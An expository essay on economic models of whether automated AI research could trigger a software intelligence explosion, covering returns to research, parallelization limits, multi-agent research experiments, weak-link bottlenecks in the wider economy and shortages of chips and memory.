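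Eth and Davidson estimate r by comparing how fast algorithms improved with how fast the number of researchers grew. Their central estimates are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for image recognition and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. These figures measure only efficiency, but software research also gives AI new abilities, so they raise their estimate for AI to between 1 and 4. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had more computing power every year and researchers in a software intelligence explosion would not. For comparison, the economy-wide d of about 3 in Restrepo's formula corresponds to an r of one third, so the loop can sustain itself only if software has unusually high returns to research.

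More computing power may have mattered in the past because researchers need chips to test their ideas. More copies don't add chips for experiments, although better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. Small experiments can also replace some large ones. For example, OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. But some past discoveries may have been easy only because nobody had worked at that scale before, and researchers with a fixed stock of chips can't keep moving to larger scales.

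Training takes time too, often months for a leading model. Eth and Davidson answer that developers can use part of each efficiency gain to finish sooner. With a 30-fold gain, for example, a developer could train a model ten times as large in a third of the time. They therefore expect retraining to delay an explosion but not prevent it. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) finds that when research is very productive, the length of the development cycle starts to limit how fast progress can accelerate. If each cycle took at least three months, there would be at most four generations of AI a year, however many researchers worked on each.

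In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) used a simulation based on these considerations and found a 60 per cent chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress at the recent pace into one year. The result depends on the initial speed-up from automation, on r, and on how far software is from its physical limits. The simulation keeps compute for experiments constant, as the definition of a software intelligence explosion requires. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that guesswork and subjective judgement strongly influence the results.

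### Why many novices can't replace one expert

The standard equation treats research effort as a single quantity, which implies that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI finds it implausible that any number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Similarly, a million copies of a mediocre model may not replace one excellent researcher.

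His alternative divides AI research into many tasks. AI can do some of them, and only people can do the rest. "Capability" in his model is the share of tasks AI can do, and "efficiency" is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of compute. He counts better work on a task AI can already do as a gain in efficiency, because he treats a better result as equivalent to getting the same result with less compute. The tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution σ below one.

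If efficiency improves but capability doesn't, the tasks left to people become the weak link. Even with unlimited AI labour, total research can't exceed

L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

where L is the amount of human research labour and α is the share of tasks that AI can do. Tadepalli's preferred value for σ is 0.61. If AI can do half the tasks, research can then rise to at most 5.9 times what the people could do alone. If it can do 90 per cent, the ceiling is about 370 times.

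If AI becomes more capable but no more efficient, a developer with a fixed number of chips runs out of AI labour. Suppose it employs 100 people and its chips can do the work of 1,000 more. Even if AI learns to do nearly every task, total research can't exceed the work of 1,100 people, because the same computing time has to cover more tasks. Copying the weights again doesn't add labour unless efficiency improves, since the new copy would take computing time from the others.

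An explosion therefore requires both

λη > β and λμ > (1 − σ)β.

Here a 1 per cent improvement in technology raises efficiency by η per cent and shrinks the share of tasks only people can do by μ per cent. The first condition resembles Eth and Davidson's. The second is easier to meet when σ is high, because the tasks only people can do then limit the other tasks less. If either condition fails, the growth rate eventually levels off or falls, and no amount of progress on the other condition can make up for it.

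### How Tadepalli measures the two conditions

Nobody can observe η, μ or β directly, but Tadepalli shows that the returns on each side can be calculated from growth rates. If technology has grown steadily, growth in research effort must have just offset the rising difficulty of ideas. The return on one side is then the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. The return on the other is the rate at which people's share of tasks shrinks, also divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both returns have to be above one.

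For research effort he uses the staff of leading AI developers, which has grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022. For efficiency he combines four sources, giving half the weight to the first and a sixth to each of the others:

- The compute that open-weight models need to reach a fixed score on graduate-level science questions fell 3.2-fold a year, after allowing for cheaper hardware.
- The compute needed to train a language model to a fixed standard halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023.
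- For image recognition, it halved every nine months.
- Improvements that help equally at any scale of compute made training only 2.6 times as efficient over the whole period from 2012 to 2023.

The weighted average is a gain of about 2.5-fold a year. As continuous growth rates, efficiency grows at 0.92 a year and staff at 0.86, so the returns are 0.92/0.86, or 1.07. Each doubling of cumulative research makes AI 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the doubling needed to keep the loop going. The first source alone would give returns of about 1.4, and the last would give 0.1. Prices for a fixed level of AI performance have fallen much faster than 2.5-fold a year, but they also reflect cheaper hardware and developers' choice to spend more on training so that models cost less to run.

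To measure capability, Tadepalli uses the time horizons published by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. Horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46 per cent of that growth to software and the rest to more training compute. He uses the times people took on METR's test tasks to estimate how research work divides between short and long tasks, and finds that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work still left to people.

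This gives capability returns of 3.45. The weakest part of the calculation is its small sample of long tasks, because only 15 of the 96 tasks with measured times took people more than four hours. If he included tasks of an hour or more in the same fit, the returns would be about 1.4. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, however, METR reported in November 2026 that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months. With the other numbers unchanged, that would raise the capability returns to about 4.1, but it would not change the figure for efficiency, which is closer to the threshold.

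| | Estimate | 95 per cent interval | Share of simulations above one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both conditions met | | | 49% |

Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs. The capability and efficiency conditions both held in 49 per cent of them. Only the capability condition held in 37 per cent, only the efficiency condition in 7 per cent, and neither in the remaining 7 per cent. He warns that 49 per cent is not the probability of an explosion, because the data are too poor to support one. A more reliable finding is that efficiency was the weaker side in 80 per cent of the simulations. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, compared with 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest.

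His model leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments, which could change the answer greatly. Whitfill and Wu, whose work he cites, estimated how easily labour can replace compute in AI research, and got an elasticity of 2.58 when they counted all research compute and about zero when they counted only experiments at the largest scale. Additional copies could make up for scarce experiments if the elasticity is 2.58, but would add almost nothing at zero unless the number of experiments rose too.

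Tadepalli's model also leaves out factors that could make progress faster. It treats AI that chooses research directions better than any person as only an efficiency gain on that one task. It also assumes people always keep some share of the work, so it can't describe fully automated research. Cunningham and colleagues' list of things economists still need to model includes research taste, the ability to tell which ideas are worth trying, and the returns to research when growth is unsteady, as it would be in an explosion.

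### How much research can happen at once

Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that adding researchers can't speed up progress without limit. However many of today's engineers join a robot factory, its productivity won't double in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. The exponent λ doesn't capture this limit. It makes extra researchers less productive, but with a λ of 0.5, a million times as many researchers always make progress a thousand times as fast.

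He proposes that useful research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers and equipment or the "parallelization technology". He uses that term for whatever lets people or machines divide research, do the parts at the same time and combine the results. Examples would be a good simulator of the factory, which would let engineers test many changes at once, and software that coordinates a team of AI agents.

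One limit comes from steps that have to be done in order. Suppose a project takes one agent 100 days, and ten of those days are spent on experiments that each depend on the one before. If the other 90 days of work divide perfectly, ten agents finish in 19 days and a hundred in just under 11. The project takes at least ten days however many agents work on it. Faster chips or shorter experiments could reduce that minimum, but adding more chips of the same speed could not.

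Another limit is that identical copies have similar biases, so they tend to overlook the same ideas. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than Einstein and Niels Bohr did together. Copies must also avoid repeating each other's work, learn from each other's results and agree on which directions deserve more effort. Only a limited number can work together productively at any given time, and raising that number is also a research problem.

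Trammell accepts that copies would be much easier to coordinate than people. They can start with the same weights and context, and share code and records of experiments without years of education or any onboarding. This removes many of the costs researchers have measured in passing skills between people. He expects automation to cause a large one-time jump in the number of researchers who can usefully work together, but not to remove the limit on that number.

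What happens next depends on how fast parallelization technology improves as AI does.

| Improvement in parallelization technology | Result once AI does all the research |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as the growth in effective research inputs | The explosion happens as in the standard model |
| Slower than that, but faster than the technology frontier | An explosion still happens, but more slowly |
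| Only fast enough to sustain exponential growth | Growth may be faster, but it doesn't keep accelerating |

Under this theory, an r above one is necessary but no longer sufficient for a software intelligence explosion. However, the limit applies only to the number of researchers. Each copy could still become a better researcher, and developers could train copies to differ more in how they think than members of a human team do. Unlike human employees, copies presumably won't leave to found a competitor.

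### Experiments with teams of agents

Several research groups have tested AI agents that do research together. In *AutoScientists* (2026), agents tried to improve the program that trains a small language model. Agents that organised themselves into teams needed 34 experiments to reach a quality that took a single agent 65. The teams specialised in the model's design, its training schedule and the method for adjusting its weights, and ran experiments at the same time. In another comparison, the single agent found no improvement in 100 experiments. The teams found seven improvements in quite different parts of the program, although one was only a recalibration of the starting result.

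Parallel work can also save time with physical experiments. *ENPIRE* (2026) gave each agent its own robot and let the agents copy or merge one another's successful training methods. With more pairs of agents and robots, the group found a reliable method in much less time. However, each additional copy of the agent needed another robot.

Sharing results doesn't always help. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) compared three ways of organising agents that were speeding up programs for graphics chips. In all seven comparisons, agents that shared their experience and had specialised roles did best. Their programs ran in 1.9 to 27.5 per cent less time than those of agents working independently, and in 1.3 to 33.9 per cent less time than those of agents that shared but had no specialised roles. These ranges imply that in at least one comparison, agents that only shared did worse than agents that worked alone. We'd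 expect this if sharing leads similar agents to pursue the same idea.

*Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) found another reason why teams get stuck. Agents stopped making progress well before using up their budget, whether they worked for longer or in parallel. As an agent's record of earlier attempts grew, it made more cautious proposals. Teams that communicated but discarded part of this history did 10 per cent better on average than strong teams of parallel agents. Shared context therefore has a drawback as well as the benefit Trammell describes.

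Agents can already do substantial AI research when the goal is easy to score. In *Athanor* (2026), four agents further trained a small Alibaba model that had received only its basic training. After 104 hours and about $12,000 of computation, the model scored 67.3 on six tasks, up from 15.9. Alibaba's finished version scored 66.5. The agents combined known methods and fixed problems as they found them. The clearest remaining limit was the limited diversity of their ideas.

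*AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes twelve weeks of automated research on two commercial systems, during which people supplied some of the ideas the agent had missed. On one system, the largest improvement from any single instruction came after a person suggested a new way to represent the data, which the agent had not found by changing its code step by step. On the other, more than 150 attempts showed that two goals conflicted within the existing model, and a person then solved the problem by adding a separate processing step.

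These results support both sides of Trammell's argument. Teams save time, particularly when their members work on different things, but several teams ran short of new ideas or useful ways to share them. None of the experiments was large enough to show how a hundred thousand copies would perform. *Athanor* used four agents, and *AutoScientists* formed three teams. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem for a fixed time, such as making NanoGPT, a small language model, cheaper to train. Researchers could then see how many agents can work on a problem before they begin to duplicate one another's work, and whether better coordination tools change that number.

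### Feedback between fields of research

A feedback loop confined to AI software might die out while a wider one accelerates. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of research sectors in which progress or automation in one makes research in others more productive. Higher output also pays for more research. In the model, growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic feedbacks together are strong enough to overcome the rising difficulty of finding new ideas.

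Two weak feedback loops can combine into a strong one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a 1 per cent improvement in AI software leads to a further 0.8 per cent improvement in software and a 0.4 per cent improvement in another field. A 1 per cent improvement in that field leads to a further 0.5 per cent there and 0.4 per cent in software. Either loop alone would die out, because each round of gains would be smaller than the last. Together, an initial 1 per cent gain in software produces software gains of 0.80, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.91 per cent in the next four rounds, and the gains keep growing.

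Sharing between companies can have the same effect. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* finds that if developers' improvements spread to their competitors, the industry can sustain accelerating progress even when no single developer could alone. Distillation, published research and employees who change jobs could therefore speed up takeoff and shorten the leader's advantage.

Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI progress. It assumes that AI fully automates software research and that automation in the other sectors reaches only 5 per cent. The simulated economy reaches a singularity within six years, meaning that the formula gives infinite output. Bottlenecks don't change this result if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough, a requirement similar to Tadepalli's capability condition.

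The six-year figure assumes that software research is fully automated, so it isn't a forecast of when an explosion would happen. The model also lets rising output fund more research, whereas Tadepalli holds chips and people fixed. Even if efficiency returns are close to one, as he finds, the wider loop could still accelerate. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the odds of sustained acceleration at about 50 per cent from software alone, 65 per cent from better chip technology and 80 per cent from greater chip production.

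### Which estimates depend on copying

Copying gives the software loop a large initial workforce and turns every later efficiency gain into extra researchers immediately, because new copies need no training of their own. But in the standard equation, the size of the workforce affects only when an explosion happens. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) shows that permanently moving a constant share θ of the automated workforce to other work multiplies the time to an explosion by (1 − θ)^(−λ). If λ is 0.5, moving half the copies makes that time 41 per cent longer.

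Developers could prevent the explosion by moving a growing share of copies to other work. To keep progress exponential under the paper's central values, they would have to divert 47 per cent of the workforce once AI was ten times as capable as today, and 85 per cent once it was a thousand times as capable. Trammell's limit could have a similar effect without anyone choosing it, if a growing share of the copies had nothing useful to add.

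Some estimates of takeoff speed barely depend on copying. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a study of how governments could verify limits on AI, uses a model in which AI goes from automating programming to outperforming top experts in 18 months. The model assumes that compute doubles every six months, that quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of research, and that, with the same compute, AI at the end of the period makes research ten times as fast as AI at the start would.

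If compute stayed constant but better AI still sped up research, the model's equations would give about 32 months instead of 18. If compute kept growing but better AI didn't speed up research, they would give about 30. The tenfold gain may come from more copies, better ideas or both, and the model doesn't separate them.

| Estimate | What copying contributes | What else it depends on |
|---|---|---|
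| Eth and Davidson: software first doubles every month or two | The large initial workforce | Compute needed to match one human researcher |
| Davidson and Houlden: 60% chance of over three years' progress in one | Part of the initial speed-up | Returns to research and distance to physical limits |
| Tadepalli: 49% of simulations explode | Efficiency gains become extra researchers at once | Mainly how fast efficiency improves |
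| Davidson and colleagues: singularity within six years | Cheap labour for automated software research | Feedback between sectors and spending on research |
| *Agreements Have a Clock*: 18 months | Not modelled separately | Growth of compute and AI's effect on research speed |

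## Tasks that copies cannot do, and how much they hold back output

The explosion that Davidson and colleagues simulated depends on AI taking over the remaining tasks fast enough. If it doesn't, those tasks limit output, and extra copies of the skills AI already has add less and less to it.

The economist Charles Jones, who helped introduce the weak-link argument to the economics of AI, points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that people now have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but are not 100 million times as productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but somebody still has to decide which matrix to invert.

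### An economy with two tasks

Imagine an economy that produces only houses. People design them and people build them, and half of all spending goes on each task. AI copies then take over the design work. With an elasticity of substitution of one half, output Y follows

1/Y = s/C + (1 − s)/H

where C is the amount of design work, H is the amount of building work and s is the share of spending that went on design at the start. C, H and Y all start at 1.

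With unlimited copies the term s/C vanishes, which leaves Y = H/(1 − s), or

Y = 1/(1 − s)

if the builders do the same amount of work as before. With s at 50 per cent, output doubles and can go no higher. It rises at all only because better plans save the builders some time and material.

Software accounts for about 2 per cent of US GDP. By the same formula, unlimited software would multiply output by 1/0.98, a gain of 2 per cent. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, give the limit for any elasticity σ below one:

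Y = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

The table shows how high output could rise, as a multiple of its old level. Jones and Tonetti use a third of GDP as a rough figure for all human cognitive work.

| Elasticity | Software, 2% of GDP | Cognitive work, a third of GDP | Half of GDP | Half of GDP, if freed workers all move to the other half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.005 | 1.11 | 1.19 | 2.4 |
| 0.3 | 1.009 | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2.7 |
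| 0.5 | 1.02 | 1.5 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 1.06 | 3.4 | 8 | 16 |
| 1 | No limit | No limit | No limit | No limit |

The last column extends Jones and Tonetti's example by assuming that the designers retrain and become as good at building as the builders, which doubles H. The formula's low limits therefore apply when nobody changes jobs. At an elasticity of 0.3, moving the workers raises output more than unlimited design work does.

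In their March 2026 paper, Jones and Tonetti used an elasticity of 0.3. The preferred estimate in one survey of the elasticity between capital and labour is also 0.3. Jones and Tonetti treat such estimates as an upper limit, because these include the effect of firms automating more tasks when wages rise. According to the blog Bayesian Investor, a later version of the paper uses 0.2.

Computers' share of income also suggests a low elasticity. In the housing example, design's share of spending falls from 50 per cent to 9 per cent when the amount of design grows tenfold, because its price drops faster than its use grows. Similarly, the share of US business income going to computers and related equipment fell from about 4.3 per cent around 2000 to about 3 per cent more recently, although computing power grew enormously. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share should have risen.

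Weak links make output fall much more when a task fails than it rises when the task improves. Neely (2026), in *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not*, quotes two results from Jones and Tonetti's model. If tasks worth 1 per cent of GDP become ten times as productive, output rises by less than 1 per cent. If they become a tenth as productive, output immediately falls by 68 per cent. The 68 per cent loss is consistent with an elasticity of substitution of 0.2; at 0.3, the loss would be 39 per cent. Jones concludes that weak links may delay AI's benefits and make its dangers arrive sooner, because someone using AI to hack the financial system would need to break only one link.

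### What automation has added to growth

Jones and Tonetti want to know how much of past growth came from automation. They study total factor productivity, the part of output growth that growth in capital and labour can't account for, and split it up as follows:

productivity growth = baseline + (capital's share of income) × (machine improvement − human improvement).

The baseline includes people's improvement at their tasks and everything unrelated to automation, such as better products. Productivity in US private business grew by 1.2 per cent a year between 1950 and 2023. The baseline was −0.1 per cent a year at most, capital's share averaged 35 per cent, and machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Almost all the growth therefore came from machines getting better at the tasks they had taken over.

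In this accounting, switching a task from people to machines does not itself add to growth. A firm switches when the machine becomes as cheap as the worker, so the switch doesn't change its costs. The gain comes later, as the machine improves faster than the worker. If it improves 3.6 per cent a year faster, after 20 years it will do about twice as much as the worker for the same money.

Growth has depended on extending machines to new tasks as well as improving them. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, but machines had kept improving at the same pace, at least 87 per cent of later productivity growth would not have happened. Farmers would have had excellent threshing machines, but the jobs still done by hand would have limited output.

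These results rely heavily on one unusual measurement. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate what share of each task machines did in each decade. By its estimates, machines did 33 per cent of private business tasks in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023, so they took over about 1.7 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year. If the true rate were half as high, the minimum lead of machines over people would shrink from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti called their March figures preliminary and issued a newer version in November.

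Copied AI skills may also break the rule that switching to machines adds nothing to output. The rule assumes that machines become competitive with people gradually, so that the two cost the same on the day of the switch. But a new model can already be far cheaper than a person when it is released, as in Epoch AI's debugging example, and every customer gets access at once. Output then jumps when firms switch, although the formula above still limits the size of the jump.

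### A slow future and a fast one

Jones and Tonetti project future growth with a model in which automation leads to more automation. The economy spends a fixed share of its output on research, which produces ideas that improve machines much more than they improve people. Tasks differ in how well they suit machines. As machines improve and wages rise, automating the next most suitable task becomes cheaper than paying people to do it, which raises output and pays for more research. Research uses the same kinds of tasks as the rest of the economy, so automation speeds it up too.

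The slow scenario assumes machines keep their past lead of 3.6 percentage points a year. The fast one applies the 9.5 points that Jones and Tonetti measured in computer manufacturing to the whole economy. Jones (2026) gave updated results in May, in slides also titled *A.I. and Our Economic Future*.

In the slow scenario, growth in income per person rises from 2 per cent a year to 2.3 per cent in 2040, 2.6 per cent in 2060 and 3 per cent in 2080. Income is only 4 per cent higher in 2040 than under steady growth, and 15 per cent higher in 2060. In the fast scenario, growth reaches 7.3 per cent in 2030 and 13 per cent in 2040, when income is 3.2 times its level under steady growth. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential task.

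The fast scenario also starts with growth of 4.7 per cent a year, more than twice the old rate. Recent US productivity growth is less than half of 4.7 per cent, so the economy is not yet following that scenario.

If machines eventually do every task, growth explodes in both scenarios, but if people must do 3 per cent of tasks forever, growth ends up at 0.5 per cent a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. In the slow scenario, these two futures look the same for about 75 years, so we couldn't tell from the next few decades of growth figures which one we were in.

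Jones and Tonetti also give a rough test of whether growth will explode if the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it. It will if

[0.5 + x/(1 − σ)] / 3 > 1

where x is the percentage of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. With σ at 0.3, the past rate of 1.7 per cent gives 0.98 and the computer industry's rate of about 4 per cent gives 2.1. The slow scenario is thus just below the threshold, and a rate of 1.8 per cent would put it above. It is slow in the sense that its large effects take more than a century to arrive. Its growth rate eventually approaches 19 per cent a year.

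Jones still considers AI important despite weak links. In the journal version of his essay, which also appeared in Chinese as *AI与我们的经济未来* (2026), he says that growth could exceed 5 per cent a year if AI removed nearly all of them. According to a disclosure on the same page, he took leave from Stanford to become a paid employee of Anthropic from 30 June 2026, after finishing the essay.

### Could AI take over the remaining tasks faster?

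The blog Bayesian Investor forecasts growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040, mainly because its author expects robots to match a typical worker at general labour by about 2030. On this view, AI changed when developers moved from building a separate system for each task to building systems that apply what they learn on one task to others. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, so they could hardly show such a change.

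The rate of automation shows the gap between the two views most clearly. At 1.7 per cent a year, it takes 41 years to automate half of the tasks people still do. At 4 per cent, it takes 17 years. Someone who expected capable robots in 2030 might predict that machines would take over nine-tenths of those tasks in ten years. That would require a rate of 23 per cent a year, more than five times the rate in the computer industry.

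Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, criticises the model for having only one stock of ideas, which improves machines at every task according to a fixed pattern. In reality, whoever automated a bottleneck would make a fortune, so companies would aim their research at it. The model also has no separate stock of AI ideas, so AI that improves AI can't advance faster than other technology. Coey suggests adding digital workers that investors can multiply much faster than the human population grows.

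Digital workers would relieve the shortage only in tasks they could do, and the two sides disagree about which tasks those are. Coey's point about aiming research at bottlenecks is harder to dismiss. But scarce work has always been expensive, so inventors have had the same incentive to target bottlenecks since 1950, and Jones and Tonetti estimate that the pace of automation has been fairly stable over that time, slowing slightly since 2000.

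Jones and Tonetti answer the objection that AI is different with their fast scenario. It passes the test for an explosion by a wide margin, but the explosion still takes about 40 years because the last human tasks hold back output for so long. Jones also gives historical examples of slow progress. Electricity and computers each took about 50 years to change the economy, and self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after the 2005 race that showed they could work.

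Self-driving cars are an imperfect precedent for general AI models because engineers built them for one task, and the lessons helped little with other kinds of work. When a general model learns a new task, all its copies gain the skill, and part of it may carry over to related tasks. Past rates of automation may therefore be a poor guide to work that AI can do on existing computers, though they are a better guide to work that needs new machines, new buildings or a change in the law.

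Some economists expect AI's abilities to explode but don expect economic growth to do the same. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) consider growth of 4 to 5 per cent a year a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years, which would be enough to double income in about 15 years. They argue that double-digit growth requires several things at once, including fast automation in every part of the economy and continued high spending on whatever AI produces. They have bet that US growth per person will stay below 15 per cent in every year through 2033.

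### Reorganising work around the scarce task

Firms can also change how they work to need less of the scarce task. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models jobs in which every task affects the value of the whole. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend more time on the others and do them better. The worker's income can rise because the remaining tasks become more valuable. Jones gives the example of radiologists, who do much more than read scans. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, said in 2016 that medical schools should stop training them, but there are now more radiologists and their pay is higher.

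The time AI saves also depends on the order of the steps. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) find that firms use AI more often where the steps that suit it are next to each other. Suppose a report takes six steps of 30 minutes each, and AI can do four of them almost instantly. A person does the other two and spends 10 minutes checking each unbroken run of AI steps. If the four AI steps come in a row, the person needs 70 minutes per report, compared with 180 without AI. If human steps split them into three groups, the person needs 90 minutes, so a firm that rearranges the steps into one run saves another 20 minutes per report with the same AI.

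Jones and Tonetti's model allows for some of this. Its tasks are broad, and people can invent new ways of doing them. Farmers first tilled the soil by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with satellite-guided tractors. In the model, each change is a better procedure for the same task. Workers in the simulations also move to tasks that machines don't yet do.

That movement can raise output a great deal. Suppose people do all the work at first and copies then take over 95 per cent of it. At an elasticity of 0.3, output rises 3.6-fold if the displaced workers sit idle. It rises 72-fold if they all move to the remaining 5 per cent and do it as well as the people already there. Real economies would fall between these figures, since displaced workers such as tax advisers would need time to become good at remaining jobs such as electrical work.

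Nobody knows how much work has to stay human. *AI's most important number has never been measured* points out that published estimates come from studies of how people spend their time now, not from the minimum human time the work requires. If a lawyer spends a fifth of the week in meetings, an estimate based on current habits puts the maximum gain at fivefold. If half of those meetings exist only to pass on information that copies could share directly, the maximum is tenfold.

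### Which weak links could last?

Jones and Tonetti's list of tasks likely to stay human for decades includes helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. Much of this is physical work in places that vary. Better AI would remove part of the obstacle, because a robot has to understand an unfamiliar room before it can work there. Bayesian Investor thinks ordinary hardware engineering now limits robots more than software does. If so, cheaper copies will make little difference by themselves, because every copy that rewires a house needs its own robot. Rules matter less here, although many places allow only licensed electricians to do the rewiring.

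The law creates a different kind of weak link when it requires a named person to take responsibility, as it may for an audit, a prescription or the design of a bridge. Better AI doesn't remove this requirement, and cheaper copies can make it more of a constraint by producing more designs than licensed engineers can sign. Legislators could remove it in a day, for instance by letting a company carry the liability and insure itself against mistakes. They would probably want a long record of safe work first, which better AI would help build. The requirement also holds back output more if the engineer redoes the calculations, which may take a week, than if they only sign, which takes a minute.

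Much of that time goes on checking, which firms often need even where no law requires it. If a person needs 12 minutes to check a task that used to take an hour, unlimited copies can raise that person's output at most fivefold. *Refuting the “weak link” hypothesis* objects to calling this checking a weak link because reviewing AI-written code for security holes, leaks of private data and wasted computing power is necessary and responsible work, which is true but does not remove the limit on output.

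Better AI reduces the need for checking by making fewer mistakes and explaining its work more clearly. Cheaper copies help when a test can show whether the work is correct, such as whether a program runs properly, because some copies can check what others produce. They help less with errors of judgement, since copies of one model tend to miss the same things. Changing the rules could let firms check less, but it would not remove the mistakes.

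Firms may also keep people involved in case the automation fails. Neely describes how Delta's system for calculating aircraft weight and balance broke down on the Sunday before Thanksgiving in 2026. More than 1,000 flights were late while crews did the calculations by hand. The better an automated system works, the less practice people get at doing its job, so a firm that wants a human fallback has to pay for training it seldom uses.

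People want some services because another person performs them. Jones mentions art, music and sport, and Moll and Imas call such services relational goods. Somebody who pays to watch people play football, for example, may have no interest in robots that play better. Only a change in taste would remove this preference. Better AI, cheaper copies and new rules would not, though disclosure rules could affect whether customers know who or what is serving them.

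Unlike a missing electrician, a lack of live concerts doesn't stop a chip factory from running at full speed, which is why Restrepo doesn't count this kind of work as a bottleneck. But it can slow GDP growth as people get richer and spend more of their income on it. Suppose that human services grow by 0.5 per cent a year and everything else grows by 20 per cent. If human services make up 30 per cent of spending, the economy grows by about 14 per cent a year. If their share rises to 80 per cent, growth falls to 4.4 per cent, even though the automated part of the economy still grows just as fast.

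## Chips, power and robots, which still have to be built

A copy that rewires houses needs a robot, and a copy that works only on a screen still needs chips and electricity. Once a skill is in a model's weights, the number of workers who have it is

N = H / h

where H is the hardware available and h is the hardware that one copy occupies. A hospital with too few radiologists lacks people with the right training. If a model could do their work, every copy would have that training, and the hospital would lack only the hardware to run more of them.

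Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the world's AI computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year, while the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold. The computing power needed to run each agent therefore fell by about 43 per cent, presumably because newer chips suit long tasks better.

Hardware is still scarce. A machine normally loses value when better ones come out, but Chiam, Xie and Wang reported in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (2026) that rents for NVIDIA's Hopper chips were rising in early 2026, when the chips were almost two generations old. They asked every cloud provider they knew for a small cluster and found that other customers had already taken all the capacity. Old chips can run a new model's weights, so a better model raises what those chips can earn. Part of the gain from copying skills therefore goes to the chips' owners.

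### From silicon wafer to finished chip

NVIDIA, Google and a few other companies design AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the logic, the part that computes, for nearly all of them, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory, stacks of fast memory that feed data to the logic. TSMC then packages the logic and memory into one unit. None of these inputs can replace another, so whichever of logic, memory or packaging capacity runs out first limits the number of finished chips.

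The main bottleneck in AI chip production has shifted from packaging to memory, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). In late 2024 and early 2025, the four leading American chip designers used nearly all of TSMC's packaging capacity. TSMC then expanded, and by the second half of 2025 the same four companies were using nearly all the world's high-bandwidth memory, which made up about two-thirds of their spending on components. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027.

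Ordinary memory has become scarce too, because it is made in the same factories as high-bandwidth memory. Chiam and colleagues estimate that a gigabyte of high-bandwidth memory takes up about three times as much wafer capacity as a gigabyte of ordinary memory. NVIDIA's B300 chip carries 288 gigabytes, so it displaces about 864 gigabytes of ordinary memory, enough for 72 phones with 12 gigabytes each. In December 2026 the market researcher IDC said that supply agreements and AI orders took about half of available memory capacity, according to Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027*. Graphics card prices have soared for the same reason, and Hively (2026) calls the outlook gloomy in *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem*.

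The supply of logic chips is nearly as tight. Chiam and colleagues call TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers one of the biggest constraints, perhaps the biggest. They expected AI to take just under 60 per cent of these wafers in 2026 and 86 per cent in 2027, leaving little for phones and computers. If TSMC gave AI a quarter of the 2026 wafers meant for phones, it could make the logic for about 700,000 more of NVIDIA's new Rubin chips, but those chips would still need additional memory. In October 2026, TSMC's chairman, C. C. Wei, said the gap between supply and demand was still large and he couldn't tell whether it would widen or narrow, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

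In late 2026, memory seems to limit output the most, with advanced logic close behind. The packaging shortage has eased. *The real bottleneck in AI chips isn't capacity* cites a forecast by the research firm TrendForce that TSMC's packaging shortfall would shrink from about 20 per cent to 10 per cent during the year.

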